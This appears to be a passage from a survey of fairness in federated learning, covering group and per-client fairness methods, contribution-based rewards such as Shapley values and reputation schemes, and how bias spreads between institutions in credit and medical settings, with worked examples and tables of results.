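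On COMPAS, a set of court records for predicting reoffending, federated averaging was 69.7% accurate, with a global disparity of 0.277 and a disparity of 0.359 at the worse of two clients. Duan and colleagues' method reduced these disparities to 0.059 and 0.094, with 64.5% accuracy. FedFACT's adjustment after training reduced them to 0.014 and 0.064, with 67.3% accuracy. Over four datasets, each divided among clients in two ways, FedFACT's adjustment lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 to 6.1 for Duan and colleagues' method.

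### Whether a lender may use the cheaper method

FedFACT's adjustment after training and Duan and colleagues' method both require the applicant's group for every decision. A bank would in effect apply one cut-off to women and another to men. The FedFACT version that changes the training uses group membership only during training, but it lost more, between 2.5 and 8.6 points on the same tests. A lender may have to accept that loss, because a separate cut-off for each sex is hard to reconcile with a ban on treating the sexes differently.

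In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains such a ban. Since a federal rule took effect on 21 July 2026, the regulation that implements the Act no longer covers neutral policies with unequal effects, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree. Such policies can still be unlawful under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Two organisations sued in October to overturn the change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. EU directives on race and sex prohibit unequal treatment in services such as credit. They also prohibit neutral practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

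These duties fall on each lender for its own decisions, so they correspond more closely to local fairness than to global fairness. Duan and colleagues write that the law requires a hospital network to be fair to everyone it serves, but they cite the Health Equity and Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that Congress never passed. So it is unclear who would be responsible for a gap that appears only when several institutions combine their figures.

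### Fairness for each client separately

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, focus on local demographic parity and argue that a single shared model is unsuitable for it. Suppose applicants' details are related to repayment in the same way at every client. Without a fairness requirement, one model would be best for all clients. If each client must approve groups at equal rates, the best model depends on which group is larger at that client, because changing decisions for the smaller group causes fewer mistakes.

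The loan example, in which 80% of women and 60% of men would repay, shows why. One bank has 90 women and 10 men as applicants, and the other has 10 women and 90 men. A perfect model would approve 80% of the women and 60% of the men at each bank. To equalise its approval rates with the fewest mistakes, the first bank would approve 80% of its men too, which means two bad loans. The second would approve only 60% of its women, which means refusing two who would repay. Both banks would then satisfy demographic parity, with a total of four mistakes in 200 decisions.

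But across both banks, 78% of women and 62% of men get loans. This global gap of 16 points is only slightly smaller than the 20 points under the perfect model. The banks would need the same approval rate to close it while keeping local parity, which would cause 20 mistakes instead of four. Two people with identical finances also have different chances of getting a loan depending on where they apply.

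Lei and colleagues' method trains a shared model for accuracy and lets each client adapt it to meet its own fairness requirement. They tested it on the Adult dataset with five clients, including one whose majority sex differed from that of the others. The figures below are for that client, and a disparity of zero means demographic parity.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, no fairness requirement | 85.1 | 0.188 |
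| Shared model with a fairness penalty | 81.9 | 0.104 |
| Client's own model with a fairness penalty | 81.9 | 0.037 |
| pFedFair | 84.7 | 0.031 |

If the client had joined the others to train a single fair model, it would have had the same accuracy as on its own and almost three times the disparity. With pFedFair, it kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary federated training. Across all five clients on both Adult and COMPAS, the method lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points compared with federated averaging. But Lei and colleagues did not set out to control global disparity, and the loan example shows how much of it can remain.

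### Clients that must protect different groups

All these methods assume that every client is concerned about the same attribute. But one bank may have a wide gap between women and men, while another has one between married and unmarried applicants. US credit law prohibits discrimination on both grounds. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, simulated this situation with census records from 20 US states, treating each state as a client. Ten states had a large disparity by sex and the other ten by marital status. The researchers created or widened many of these disparities by removing records, so real clients would probably divide less neatly.

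Corbucci and colleagues tried three fairness methods. One gives some training records more weight, one adds a penalty for disparity, and one is designed to help whichever group the model serves worst. When the federation corrected for the wrong attribute, a state's own disparity was often worse than in a model it had trained alone with no correction. But with the penalty method, states with a sex disparity benefited more from a federation that corrected for marital status. The researchers suspect that the relationship between the two attributes explains this, but they did not test it.

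A state could also train its own model and correct it for the attribute it cared about. Only some states had less disparity with the shared model than with their own corrected one, though more of them gained accuracy. Corbucci and colleagues recommend that every client train such a model as a baseline before it accepts the shared one. This seems sensible, and a bank or hospital can do it without anyone else's cooperation.

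Corbucci and colleagues then formed two federations, one for each attribute. This lowered disparity on both attributes and slightly reduced accuracy. But the server has to train two models, and each client has to disclose which of its customers its data puts at a disadvantage. A bank may be reluctant to reveal that to its competitors.

Corbucci and colleagues warn that there may be no single correction for race that works when one hospital's data disadvantage Black patients and another's disadvantage white patients. A model can also pass separate fairness tests for sex and race and still treat Black women badly. Corbucci and colleagues knew of no federated method that dealt with such combined groups.

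Any local test also needs enough people in each group. Zhang and colleagues used only two clients for COMPAS and five for their other datasets so that each would have enough records, but some sites have only a few dozen records. At a site with 20 women and 20 men and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 16 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a measured gap of 10 points when there is no real gap, or a measured gap of zero when there is one.

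## Collaborative fairness: reward in proportion to contribution

Collaborative fairness requires each client's reward to match its contribution, which is how much its participation improves the shared model. Performance fairness and group fairness do not take contribution into account.

Federated averaging gives every client the same model, but the burden of joining differs between clients. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that clients bear the costs of computation, communication and sometimes reorganisation. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021) adds the cost of collecting the data, which is high for clinical trials. Some clients also risk more than others by helping a competitor. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives the example of several banks building a shared model to score small businesses for credit. The larger banks have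 more data and may hold back, because smaller banks could use the improved model to take their customers.

A free-rider receives the model without contributing to it. It can upload random numbers instead of a real update, and the other participants may never notice. When Xu and Lyu added two free-riders to ten honest clients on a digit-recognition task, federated averaging still produced a model with 97% accuracy, because the random numbers tend to cancel out. In an ordinary project, the free-riders would have received the same model as the honest clients.

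### Measuring the match

Lyu and colleagues define collaborative fairness as the correlation between clients' contributions and their rewards. If client i contributes xᵢ and receives yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over n clients, the correlation is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / ((n − 1)·sₓ·s_y)

where sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of contributions and rewards. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is fairer. In Xu and Lyu's example, three clients contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 put them in the right order and score 0.91, while rewards of 2, 4 and 20 score a perfect 1. In the experiments of both papers, a client's contribution is the accuracy of the model it could train alone, and its reward is the accuracy of the model it ends up with.

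If every client gets the same reward, s_y is zero and the formula is undefined. Ordinary federated averaging therefore has no score. To compare it with their own method, Lyu and colleagues made the clients take turns uploading and downloading, so that they finished with very slightly different models. On handwritten digits, federated averaging then scored 0.03 with 5 clients, −0.50 with 10 and 0.60 with 20. These scores reflect accidental differences between nearly identical models, so they are poor evidence that equal rewards are unfair. The formula is also undefined when all contributions are equal, in which case Xu and Lyu reward everyone equally.

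Rewards can correlate perfectly with contributions without being proportional to them. In the example above, rewards of 101, 102 and 110 also have a correlation of 1, although the smallest contributor gets 92% of the largest contributor's reward for a tenth of the contribution. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (2024) instead divides each client's reward by its contribution and applies Jain's index to the ratios. The result is 1 for rewards of 2, 4 and 20 but only 0.69 for rewards of 101, 102 and 110, and it can still be computed when all rewards are equal. However, it is undefined for a project with a pure free-rider, because that client's reward would be divided by zero.

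### The Shapley value

The accuracy a client can reach alone shows how good its data are, but not what they add to everyone else's. The usual measure of that is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 work on cooperative games. Imagine the clients joining one at a time, with each credited for the improvement when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, write it as

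φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!]·(u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S))

The sum runs over every group S of clients that excludes client i, and |S| is the number of clients in S. The utility u(S) is the quality of the model that group would train, for instance its accuracy on a fixed test set. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before client i.

Suppose three banks judge a fraud model only by its accuracy on a test set where guessing gets 50%. Banks A and B have such similar customers that either one's data, or both together, give 80%. Bank C has few records and gets 56% alone, but its customers are different, and adding its data to A's, B's or both gives 86%. For bank A the formula gives

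(1/3)·30 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·30 + (1/3)·0 = 15

because A adds 30 points if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives after. B also gets 15. C adds 6 points whenever it arrives.

| Bank | Accuracy alone (%) | Points lost if it leaves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 56 | 6 | 6 |

C looks least valuable by the first and last measures and most valuable by the middle one. The case for preferring the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties:

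- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole improvement, here 36 points.
- Null player: a client that adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Symmetry: two clients that add the same amount to every group score the same.
- Linearity: if one measure of quality is the sum of two others, a client's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, consider linearity a poor fit for federated learning, where clients' updates build on one another and their effects do not simply add up. They aim for the other three properties. But several rules satisfy those three, so without linearity a consortium needs another reason to choose the Shapley value.

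The score also depends on who else takes part. If bank B withdrew, the model would be just as accurate and bank A's score would double to 30, even though A had contributed nothing more. A consortium that paid by Shapley value would therefore give A a reason to keep B out.

Calculating contributions exactly requires training a model for every possible group of clients, which means 15 models for the four cancer centres in the Cancer AI Alliance and 8,191 for the 13 institutions in Swift's experiments. Engineers usually avoid most of this training. Shi and colleagues describe methods that save the clients' updates and use them to approximate the model each group would have produced. Other methods sample some of the groups, though Kuznetsov and Wang warn that sampling can undervalue clients that join late or take part rarely.

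With secure aggregation, the server cannot test groups of clients because it does not see their separate updates. Each client can subtract its own update from the total and report how much worse the model becomes, but it could then inflate its own score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Everybody-Else, which calculates a client's contribution from what the others report about themselves. A client cannot directly raise its own score, but the method loses the null-player property. If a fourth bank joined the example and added nothing to any group, its Shapley value would be zero, but the Everybody-Else formula would give it 22% of the credit, compared with 24% for C. The order is still right, so the method would be safer for ranking clients than for dividing money. In tests on three medical-image datasets and CIFAR-10, it came closer to the Shapley values than the self-reported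 score did.

### Paying in money

A consortium can pay its members in cash. Shi and colleagues describe auctions in which clients name a price for taking part, and contracts that offer more for better data. These schemes assume that somebody has the money, but often the only source is what the model will earn later. For that situation Yu and colleagues (2020) set out three criteria, which both Shi and colleagues and Taik and colleagues summarise:

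- Contribution fairness: a client's payment rises with its contribution.
- Regret distribution fairness: clients differ as little as possible in their regret, the gap between what they have received so far and what the consortium owes them.
- Expectation fairness: as the payments come in, regret falls as evenly as possible across clients.

Say a consortium owes one bank $100,000 and another $50,000, and the model earns $60,000 in its first year. Paying in proportion to contribution gives the banks $40,000 and $20,000, which leaves regrets of $60,000 and $30,000. Equal regret requires payments of $55,000 and $5,000, so that each is still owed $45,000. The first bank has then received 55% of what it was owed, and the second 10%. Yu and colleagues' payment scheme balances regret against other aims, including how long each client has waited, so its payments need not be this uneven. But proportional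 payment and equal regret can conflict, and a contract would have to specify which takes priority.

According to *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards*, paying clients after training has two practical drawbacks: contributions are hard to price, and clients may leave the collaboration early.

### Paying in better and worse models

The alternative is to give larger contributors a better model. Shi and colleagues describe one method, which sorts clients into levels and trains a separate model for each level. *Aequa* (2025) uses a network that can run at several widths, and a client's contribution determines the quality of the version it receives.

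A formula from Sim and colleagues (2020), which *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (2021) reproduces, sets how much worse the lesser versions should be:

rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ · v(N)

Here φ* is the highest Shapley value, v(N) is the value of the model that all clients train together, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0 every client gets the full model, and at ρ = 1 rewards are proportional to the Shapley values. In the bank example with ρ = 1, A and B get the full 36-point improvement, and C gets 6/15 of it, or 14.4 points. C's model is therefore 64.4% accurate instead of 86%, but C could reach only 56% alone, so it has a reason to stay.

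But copying a model takes almost no resources, and giving C a worse one takes the full 21.6 points of accuracy from C's customers without improving the model at A or B. A and B gain only a lead over a competitor. Money works differently, because a dollar paid to one bank is not available to another. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines predictions and cash as rewards for parties with different budgets, so that what each receives depends on what it contributed and what it paid.

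### A reputation scheme, round by round

Xu and Lyu's method adjusts the rewards during training, using a reputation that the server keeps for each client. One round goes as follows:

1. Each client trains on its own data and uploads its update.
2. The server rescales the updates to the same length and adds them together, giving more weight to clients with higher reputations.
3. The server compares the direction of each client's update with that of the combined update, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
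4. The client's new reputation is 95% its old one and 5% this similarity. If it falls below a third of an equal share, the server removes the client for good.
5. The server sends each remaining client part of the combined update, minus the client's own share. The client with the highest reputation gets every entry, and one with half that reputation gets only the largest half of the entries. Each client adds what it receives to its own model.

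The clients' models therefore drift apart. With ten clients holding different amounts of handwritten digits, the correlation between contribution and reward was 0.98. Average accuracy was 95%, compared with 88% for clients training alone and 92% under federated averaging, so unequal rewards did not lower the average here. On CIFAR-10, with clients that held different numbers of image categories, the correlation was 0.999. The most accurate client reached 54%, compared with 44% for the best client training alone, but the average rose only from 31% to 35%.

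The scheme removed free-riders within five rounds. But in tests with five honest clients and two, five or ten that deliberately mislabelled one digit as another, the server expelled the honest clients in nearly every case. Xu and Lyu acknowledge that the method has trouble telling such attackers apart from honest clients with smaller or poorer datasets.

The weakness is in step 3, which treats agreement with the combined update as a sign of quality. Shi and colleagues object that when clients' data differ, an unusual update may contain what the others lack. For example, Bank C improves the model because its customers are unlike those of A and B, but that same difference might make its updates point in a different direction.

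Lyu and colleagues' earlier version avoids this by testing each update on a validation set held by the server. But somebody must supply that set, and a client whose customers are missing from it will appear to contribute little. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, call assessing contributions a key unsolved issue and propose a payment rule that can work without a test set. The rule pays two clients for giving matching answers to the same task and deducts payment if their answers to different tasks also match, so a client cannot profit by always giving the same answer. Under the paper's assumptions, honest reporting pays best as long as fewer than half the clients are dishonest, so this rule also relies on the majority being right.

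### Scores that change with the method

A client's contribution score can also depend on the rule the server uses to combine updates, even when the clients and their data stay the same. In *FEDRANDOM*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) compared eight such rules across 324 simulated scenarios with four image datasets. They expressed each client's estimated Shapley value as a share of the total credit. In three CIFAR-10 settings, the standard deviation of a client's share across rules averaged 5.4 to 6.7 percentage points. If a consortium were dividing $1 million, that would be a typical difference of more than $50,000. Geimer and colleagues point out that clients may then argue for whichever rule pays them most.

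The proposed remedy is to pick one of five rules at random in each round, repeat the whole training many times and average the scores. This reduced the standard deviation in the same settings to between 0.5 and 1.1 points. In 85% of scenarios, the scores were also closer than an average over the eight rules to the "ground truth", which was the size of each client's dataset. But if size were the right measure of contribution, a consortium could count records and would not need Shapley values. The experiments therefore show that the method gives more consistent scores, but they don't establish that the scores are correct.

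Scores can also vary within a single training run. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) found that they hardly changed from round to round on the Adult census records but were much less stable on CIFAR images, especially when clients were few and their data dissimilar. Many consortia of banks or hospitals fit that description, and they are also the most likely to pay by contribution.

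### Whether this is fairness at all

Taik and colleagues doubt that these methods should be called fair. Of the 121 papers they reviewed, 26 were on collaborative fairness, and only one of those 26 ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. They object mainly that such methods protect the system instead of the people it could harm. A hospital may have few or unusual records because of the population it serves, and a contribution score cannot distinguish it from a hospital that made no effort. If it then receives a weaker model, its patients are worse off because of a shortage they did not cause.

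Taik and colleagues regard free-riding as a matter of adversarial robustness, the field that deals with attacks on training. This classification affects how a wrongly accused client is treated. Researchers who build attack detectors often acknowledge false alarms and provide ways to correct them. According to Taik and colleagues, collaborative fairness schemes tend to present the exclusion of a low contributor as just, which leaves little room to ask whether the client simply lacked resources. Kuznetsov and Wang's work illustrates how fairness and robustness blur. Its title refers to fairness, but its experiments measure the model's accuracy and how far the method suppresses clients with corrupted labels.

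Still, free-riding is unfair even if a tool for catching it belongs to robustness. Honest clients contribute to a model that the free-rider benefits from without contributing, and they would have a complaint even if the model worked perfectly. Their complaint is based on desert, the idea that people should receive what they have earned through effort or merit, which has been a recognised ground of fairness since Aristotle. Xu and Lyu argue similarly that equal rewards are unfair to the participants who spent the most on collecting good data.

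Xu and Lyu's argument supports rewarding contribution better than it supports the usual ways of scoring it. They appeal to what a client spent, whereas the Shapley value measures what the model gained. A hospital might spend years recruiting patients with a rare disease and raise overall accuracy by only a fraction of a point. Banks A and B each lose half their credit only because the other has similar customers. If clients should be rewarded because they deserve it, a consortium should at least record its members' costs, which none of these scores includes.

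The other, practical defence is that large contributors may leave without rewards. Taik and colleagues ask what purpose extra incentives serve when a better model may already make joining worthwhile. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026) state the relevant condition, called individual rationality, for AI agents that learn from one another's experience. A rational client joins only if it does at least as well as it would alone. But their formula counts only the client's own performance, and a large bank that gains two points of accuracy from a project might still lose business to a rival that gains ten.

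Lyu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues argue that large contributors may hold back or leave, but they do not measure how often this happens. Kuo and colleagues found that organisations tend to choose partners of similar size, which gives the argument some support. If a large bank leaves, the customers of the smaller banks lose the benefit of its data, so the people Taik and colleagues want to protect have an interest in keeping the large bank involved.

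The strength of the objection depends on the form of the reward. If the consortium pays banks A and B in cash, C's customers can keep the model with 86% accuracy. If it instead rewards banks with models of different quality, C's customers get the one with 64.4% accuracy. The harm to patients and customers is a strong argument against degraded models, but a much weaker one against cash. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding contribution may seem reasonable between partners of equal power, such as companies. The hardest case is a group of hospitals whose model earns nothing, because any cash would have to come from the members, and a poor hospital with few records could end up paying a rich one.

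## When equal performance across institutions hides gaps between groups

A model can work equally well for every institution and still treat one group of their customers far worse than another. The simplest case has two banks that share a credit model. At each bank, 10% of customers belong to a minority, and the model makes mistakes on 5% of majority customers and 30% of minority customers. Each bank's error rate is therefore

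0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

The variance between the banks is zero, so performance fairness is perfect by that measure. But minority customers, who make up a tenth of all customers, suffer 40% of the mistakes.

A worse model would also pass. If it made mistakes on 90% of minority customers, both banks would have an error rate of 13.5% and the variance would still be zero. When two banks have the same mix of customers, any model whose error rate for each group is the same at both banks performs equally at the two banks. Minimax over banks doesn't help either, because lowering the higher of two identical error rates is the same as lowering the average. A change that raises the error rate for majority customers by one percentage point counts as an improvement only if it lowers the rate for minority customers by more than nine.

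Medical data can come close to this case. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) divided 16,681 patients of a Massachusetts eye hospital among three simulated sites. The researchers wanted the sites to have different populations, but most of the patients were white, non-Hispanic and English-speaking, which limited how different the sites could be. Only 1.6% of patients preferred Spanish, so errors on every one of them would add at most 1.6 percentage points to a model's overall error rate. The researchers reserved a fifth of the records for testing, so an even split would leave each site with about 18 such patients in its test data to reveal the problem.

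### When protecting the worst-off bank protects the worst-off group

Banks usually have different mixes of customers, and then a rule about banks can protect groups to some extent. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, worked out how far. Let r_a(h) be the average loss of model h on group a, and let p(a|k) be group a's share of client k's population. They assume that members of a group have similar data at every client, so a client's loss is the average of the group losses, weighted by its own population:

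r_k(h) = Σ p(a|k)·r_a(h), summed over groups a

Minimax over clients uses the least favourable client weights λ_k, as before. Substituting the first formula gives

Σ λ_k·r_k(h) = Σ μ_a·r_a(h), where μ_a = Σ p(a|k)·λ_k

Any set of weights on clients is therefore also a set of weights on groups. But client weights can produce only some group weights, because μ_a is group a's share in a blend of the clients' populations, whereas minimax over groups allows any weights that add up to 1. By the lemma, if some blend of the clients' populations gives each group the weight it has in the solution to the group problem, the minimax model for clients is also the minimax model for groups.

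Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of one bank's customers and 20% of another's, and the banks must choose between two models. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Model | Majority | Minority | Bank with 10% minority | Bank with 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 30 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Y | 10 | 12 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

The worst-bank rule favours X, by 10.0 to 10.4. The worst-group rule favours Y, by 12 to 30.

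The lemma explains the disagreement. Any blend of these two populations gives the minority a weight m between 10% and 20%. Model X has a weighted error of (5 + 25m)% and model Y has (10 + 2m)%, so Y does better only when m exceeds 5/23, or about 21.7%, which no blend reaches. If the second bank's minority share were 22% instead of 20%, its error rate would be 10.5% under X and 10.44% under Y, and the worst-bank rule would switch to Y. This two-point change in one bank's customer base would lower the error rate for minority customers from 30% to 12%.

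Y's error rate for minority customers is 18 points lower than X's, but its overall error rate is higher at both banks, so managers who saw only the bank figures would take it for levelling down. If each bank has 1,000 customers, Y makes 54 fewer mistakes about minority customers and 85 more about majority customers. People can reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worth making, but they can't judge it from the bank totals. Variance alone would favour Y, because its error rates at the two banks (10.2% and 10.4%) are closer together than X's (7.5% and 10.0%).

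Papadaki and colleagues give two conditions under which the rules are sure to agree. In the first, every group has at least one client whose whole population belongs to it, so any set of group weights is possible. In the second, a single client's population matches the weights the group problem requires. Neither condition is necessary, because if one model is the best available for every group, both rules lead to it whatever the populations look like.

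Exact equality works differently from minimax. If each group behaves the same way at every bank and the model has the same error rate for all groups, every bank also has that error rate, because its overall rate is an average of the group rates. Equality across banks is a less reliable sign of equality across groups. With two groups, the difference between two banks' error rates equals the difference in their minority shares multiplied by the gap between the groups. For model X, that is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, so a project that accepts a 2.5-point difference between these banks is accepting a 25-point gap between their two groups of customers.

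Group fairness also doesn't guarantee performance fairness, because a model can be less accurate for the same group at one institution than at another. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients, but one has an older scanner. The model is wrong about 15% of patients in every group at that hospital and 5% in every group at the other. All groups have the same error rate within each hospital and across both combined, but patients at the hospital with the older scanner are three times as likely to get a wrong result.

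### Three ways to divide people among forty clients

Papadaki and colleagues also devised FedMinMax, a training method for the worst-group rule. In each round, the server sends out the model and a weight for each group. Every client takes one training step on all its data, counting each person by their group's weight, and returns the new parameters and its loss for each group. The server averages the parameters and shifts weight toward the groups with the highest losses. Given the same starting point and step sizes, FedMinMax produces exactly the same model as training on pooled data, but it takes many more rounds than federated averaging.

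The researchers used 40 simulated clients to compare it with agnostic federated learning, which applies minimax to clients. They divided the people in the Adult census records into four groups by sex and by whether they earned more than $50,000. The table gives the loss for each group, so lower is better.

| Rule | Who is at each client | Men, lower income | Men, higher income | Women, lower income | Women, higher income |
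|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst client | All four groups, same mix everywhere | 0.263 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 1.096 |
| Worst client | Only men or only women | 0.274 | 0.757 | 0.094 | 1.285 |
| Worst client | Only one of the four groups | 0.418 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.349 |
| Worst group | All four groups, same mix everywhere | 0.414 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.347 |

As the lemma predicts, the worst-client rule matched the worst-group rule only when each client held a single group. The second row shows why it matters how a project defines its groups. If the groups were men and women, clients that each held data from one sex would meet the lemma's condition, and the worst-client rule would protect whichever sex the model served worse. But most women in the data had lower incomes, and the model made accurate predictions for them. The women's clients therefore had a low average loss and received little weight,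 while higher-earning women had the highest loss in the table.

The worst-group rule reduced that loss from 1.096 to 0.347, but the loss for lower-earning women rose from 0.086 to 0.415. Papadaki and colleagues favour minimax because it harms better-off groups only where that is necessary to help the worst-off, but in this case the necessary harm was large.

The Adult result probably overstates how often the two rules conflict over demographic groups. The model predicted income, so part of the improvement came from giving more weight to the rarer income class. Papadaki and colleagues also predicted employment from 2018 US census data, with nine racial groups in the same proportions at every client. The loss for the worst-off group was 0.555 under the worst-client rule and 0.545 under the worst-group rule. The choice of rule matters little if much the same model suits every group.

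They tested a variant that gives each group a separate weight at each client, instead of one weight across the federation. With 40 clients that all held every group, the variant's worst-group loss on CIFAR-10 (where the groups were image categories) was 0.381, higher than the original's 0.351. Each client had too few examples of each group for its own figures to be reliable, and a small hospital would have the same problem.

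### Gaps that spread from one client to another

A bank deciding whether to join a federation needs to compare the shared model with the one it could train alone. Chang and Shokri (2023) made this comparison in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* for 51 clients, the US states and Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing, and the tasks were to predict income, public health insurance and employment. They trained a model for each client alone, a federated model, and a model on everyone's pooled data. They also added a fourth task, predicting the age of celebrities from CelebA photographs, and divided the photographs among clients at random.

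The gaps below are violations of equalised odds, in percentage points, averaged over clients. With nine racial groups, the gap is between the two groups furthest apart.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy federated (%) | Gap alone | Gap federated | Gap pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 73.8 | 78.5 | 14.6 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Income, race | 73.8 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
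| Health insurance, sex | 68.3 | 70.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance, race | 68.3 | 70.9 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Employment, sex | 75.9 | 82.3 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Employment, race | 75.9 | 82.3 | 37.4 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Age in photographs, sex | 81.2 | 86.3 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 22.2 |

On the income task, almost every state gained accuracy by joining the federation, and the gains were similar. A project that measured only performance would have recorded a clear success, but the gap between women and men widened in most states. The demographic parity gap also grew, from 16.7 to 21.7 points.

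According to the paper's abstract, federated learning produces more bias than training on pooled data. The table supports this for income and for the photographs. On health insurance and employment, however, the federated gaps were about the same as the pooled ones or smaller, and joining the federation narrowed every gap. On the income task, pooling alone would have produced 3.1 points of the 5.2-point increase in the gap between the sexes, and the pooled result varied by about 3 points between runs. The states' demographic mixes differed more on the income task than on the other two census tasks, which may be why joining did harm there. That can't be the whole explanation, since the photographs were divided at random.

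Chang and Shokri's more original finding is that joining federated training gave a fairer model to states whose own income models had wide gaps, and a less fair one to states whose gaps were narrow. To trace the cause, they removed one state's update from the average in each round, measured how the gap changed in every other state, and added up the changes over all of training. States with wide gaps tended to widen the gaps in other states, and states with narrow gaps tended to reduce them.

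Much of the effect passed through 104 of the 1,792 parameters the researchers examined, which acted directly on the input for a person's sex. States with wide gaps enlarged these parameters during local training, and averaging spread the increase to the other states. When the researchers multiplied the 104 parameters by 0.1 in the finished model, the gap fell from 19.8 points to 5, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 96 points. A lender that leaves sex out of the inputs has no such parameters to shrink, and Chang and Shokri point out that bias can still enter through related facts, such as a postcode that reveals race.

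They also weighted training records by sex and income, which reduced the gap between the sexes to 4.5 points at 78.1% accuracy. The racial gap stayed at about 52 points.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. On skin images from four medical centres, federated training widened the accuracy gap between the sexes at every centre, from 6 to 13 points at one. But it also lowered overall accuracy at all four, and results varied widely between runs, so the cause may be poor training more than bias spreading between centres.

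In *When the Server Steps In*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that does not change the clients' training. The server saves the shared models from early rounds and constructs artificial records such that training on them would move a model from one saved version to a later one. In each round after that, it computes a correction that narrows the gap between groups on those records and adds it to the clients' average. Yu and colleagues prove that this reduces unfairness in every round compared with federated averaging, and that it converges to the same best model. But if there is only one best model, both methods end with the same gap between groups, so a lasting benefit requires either several equally good models or stopping training early.

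### What it costs to pursue both aims

A project could try to satisfy both definitions at once, but correcting for groups can make performance less equal across institutions. Suppose a perfect model serves two banks, each with equal numbers of women and men. At the first bank, 70% of women and 70% of men would repay a loan. At the second, 80% of women and 60% of men would. The model already meets demographic parity at the first bank because it approves women and men at the same rate. To meet it at the second, the model would have to make at least 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions, which would put its accuracy there at least 10 points below its accuracy at the first.

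Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, address this by giving each client a fairness budget, the largest gap between groups that its model may have. Among the models that stay within every budget, the method looks for the one with the lowest loss at the worst-off client. It then lowers the average loss as far as it can without raising any client's loss. In the earlier example, a cap of 5 points on the gap between the groups' error rates would exclude model X, and the worst-bank rule would then select Y. A very tight budget may leave only useless models that give everybody the same answer.

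*Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two aims differently, using a method called mFairFL. Each client adds a penalty to its loss when a group's results differ too much from the overall results, and the penalty grows while the difference persists. The server then looks for pairs of clients whose updates conflict, meaning that their directions differ by more than a target based on earlier rounds allows. It adjusts these updates before averaging them, in an order that leaves the clients with the highest losses with the fewest conflicts with the averaged update.

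The researchers divided Adult among five clients with very different shares of women and men. In the table, the group gap measures the violation of demographic parity, and the client gap measures how uneven performance is across clients. Zero is best for both.

| Method | Aim | Accuracy (%) | Group gap | Client gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMGDA+ | Clients only | 83.7 | 0.238 | 0.063 |
| FairFed | Groups only | 75.6 | 0.009 | 0.244 |
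| FedFB | Groups only | 77.9 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| mFairFL | Both | 79.2 | 0.012 | 0.036 |

In the first two rows, each method meets one definition of fairness but does worse on the other. mFairFL did well on both, but was 4.5 points less accurate than FedMGDA+. The gap was 3.9 points on the COMPAS court records and 3.0 on a bank's marketing data. A group-fair model trained on pooled Adult data reached 81.2% accuracy, so some of the loss seems to come from keeping the data apart. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, however, because mFairFL reached 85.3% on Adult in a separate comparison in the same paper, higher than FedMGDA+.

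mFairFL also gives up some privacy. Clients report fairness measures for each group separately, along with the direction in which each measure would change the model. At a bank with few minority customers, those figures describe only a handful of people. Taik and colleagues warn that pursuing fairness can increase privacy risks in this way, by revealing sensitive attributes.

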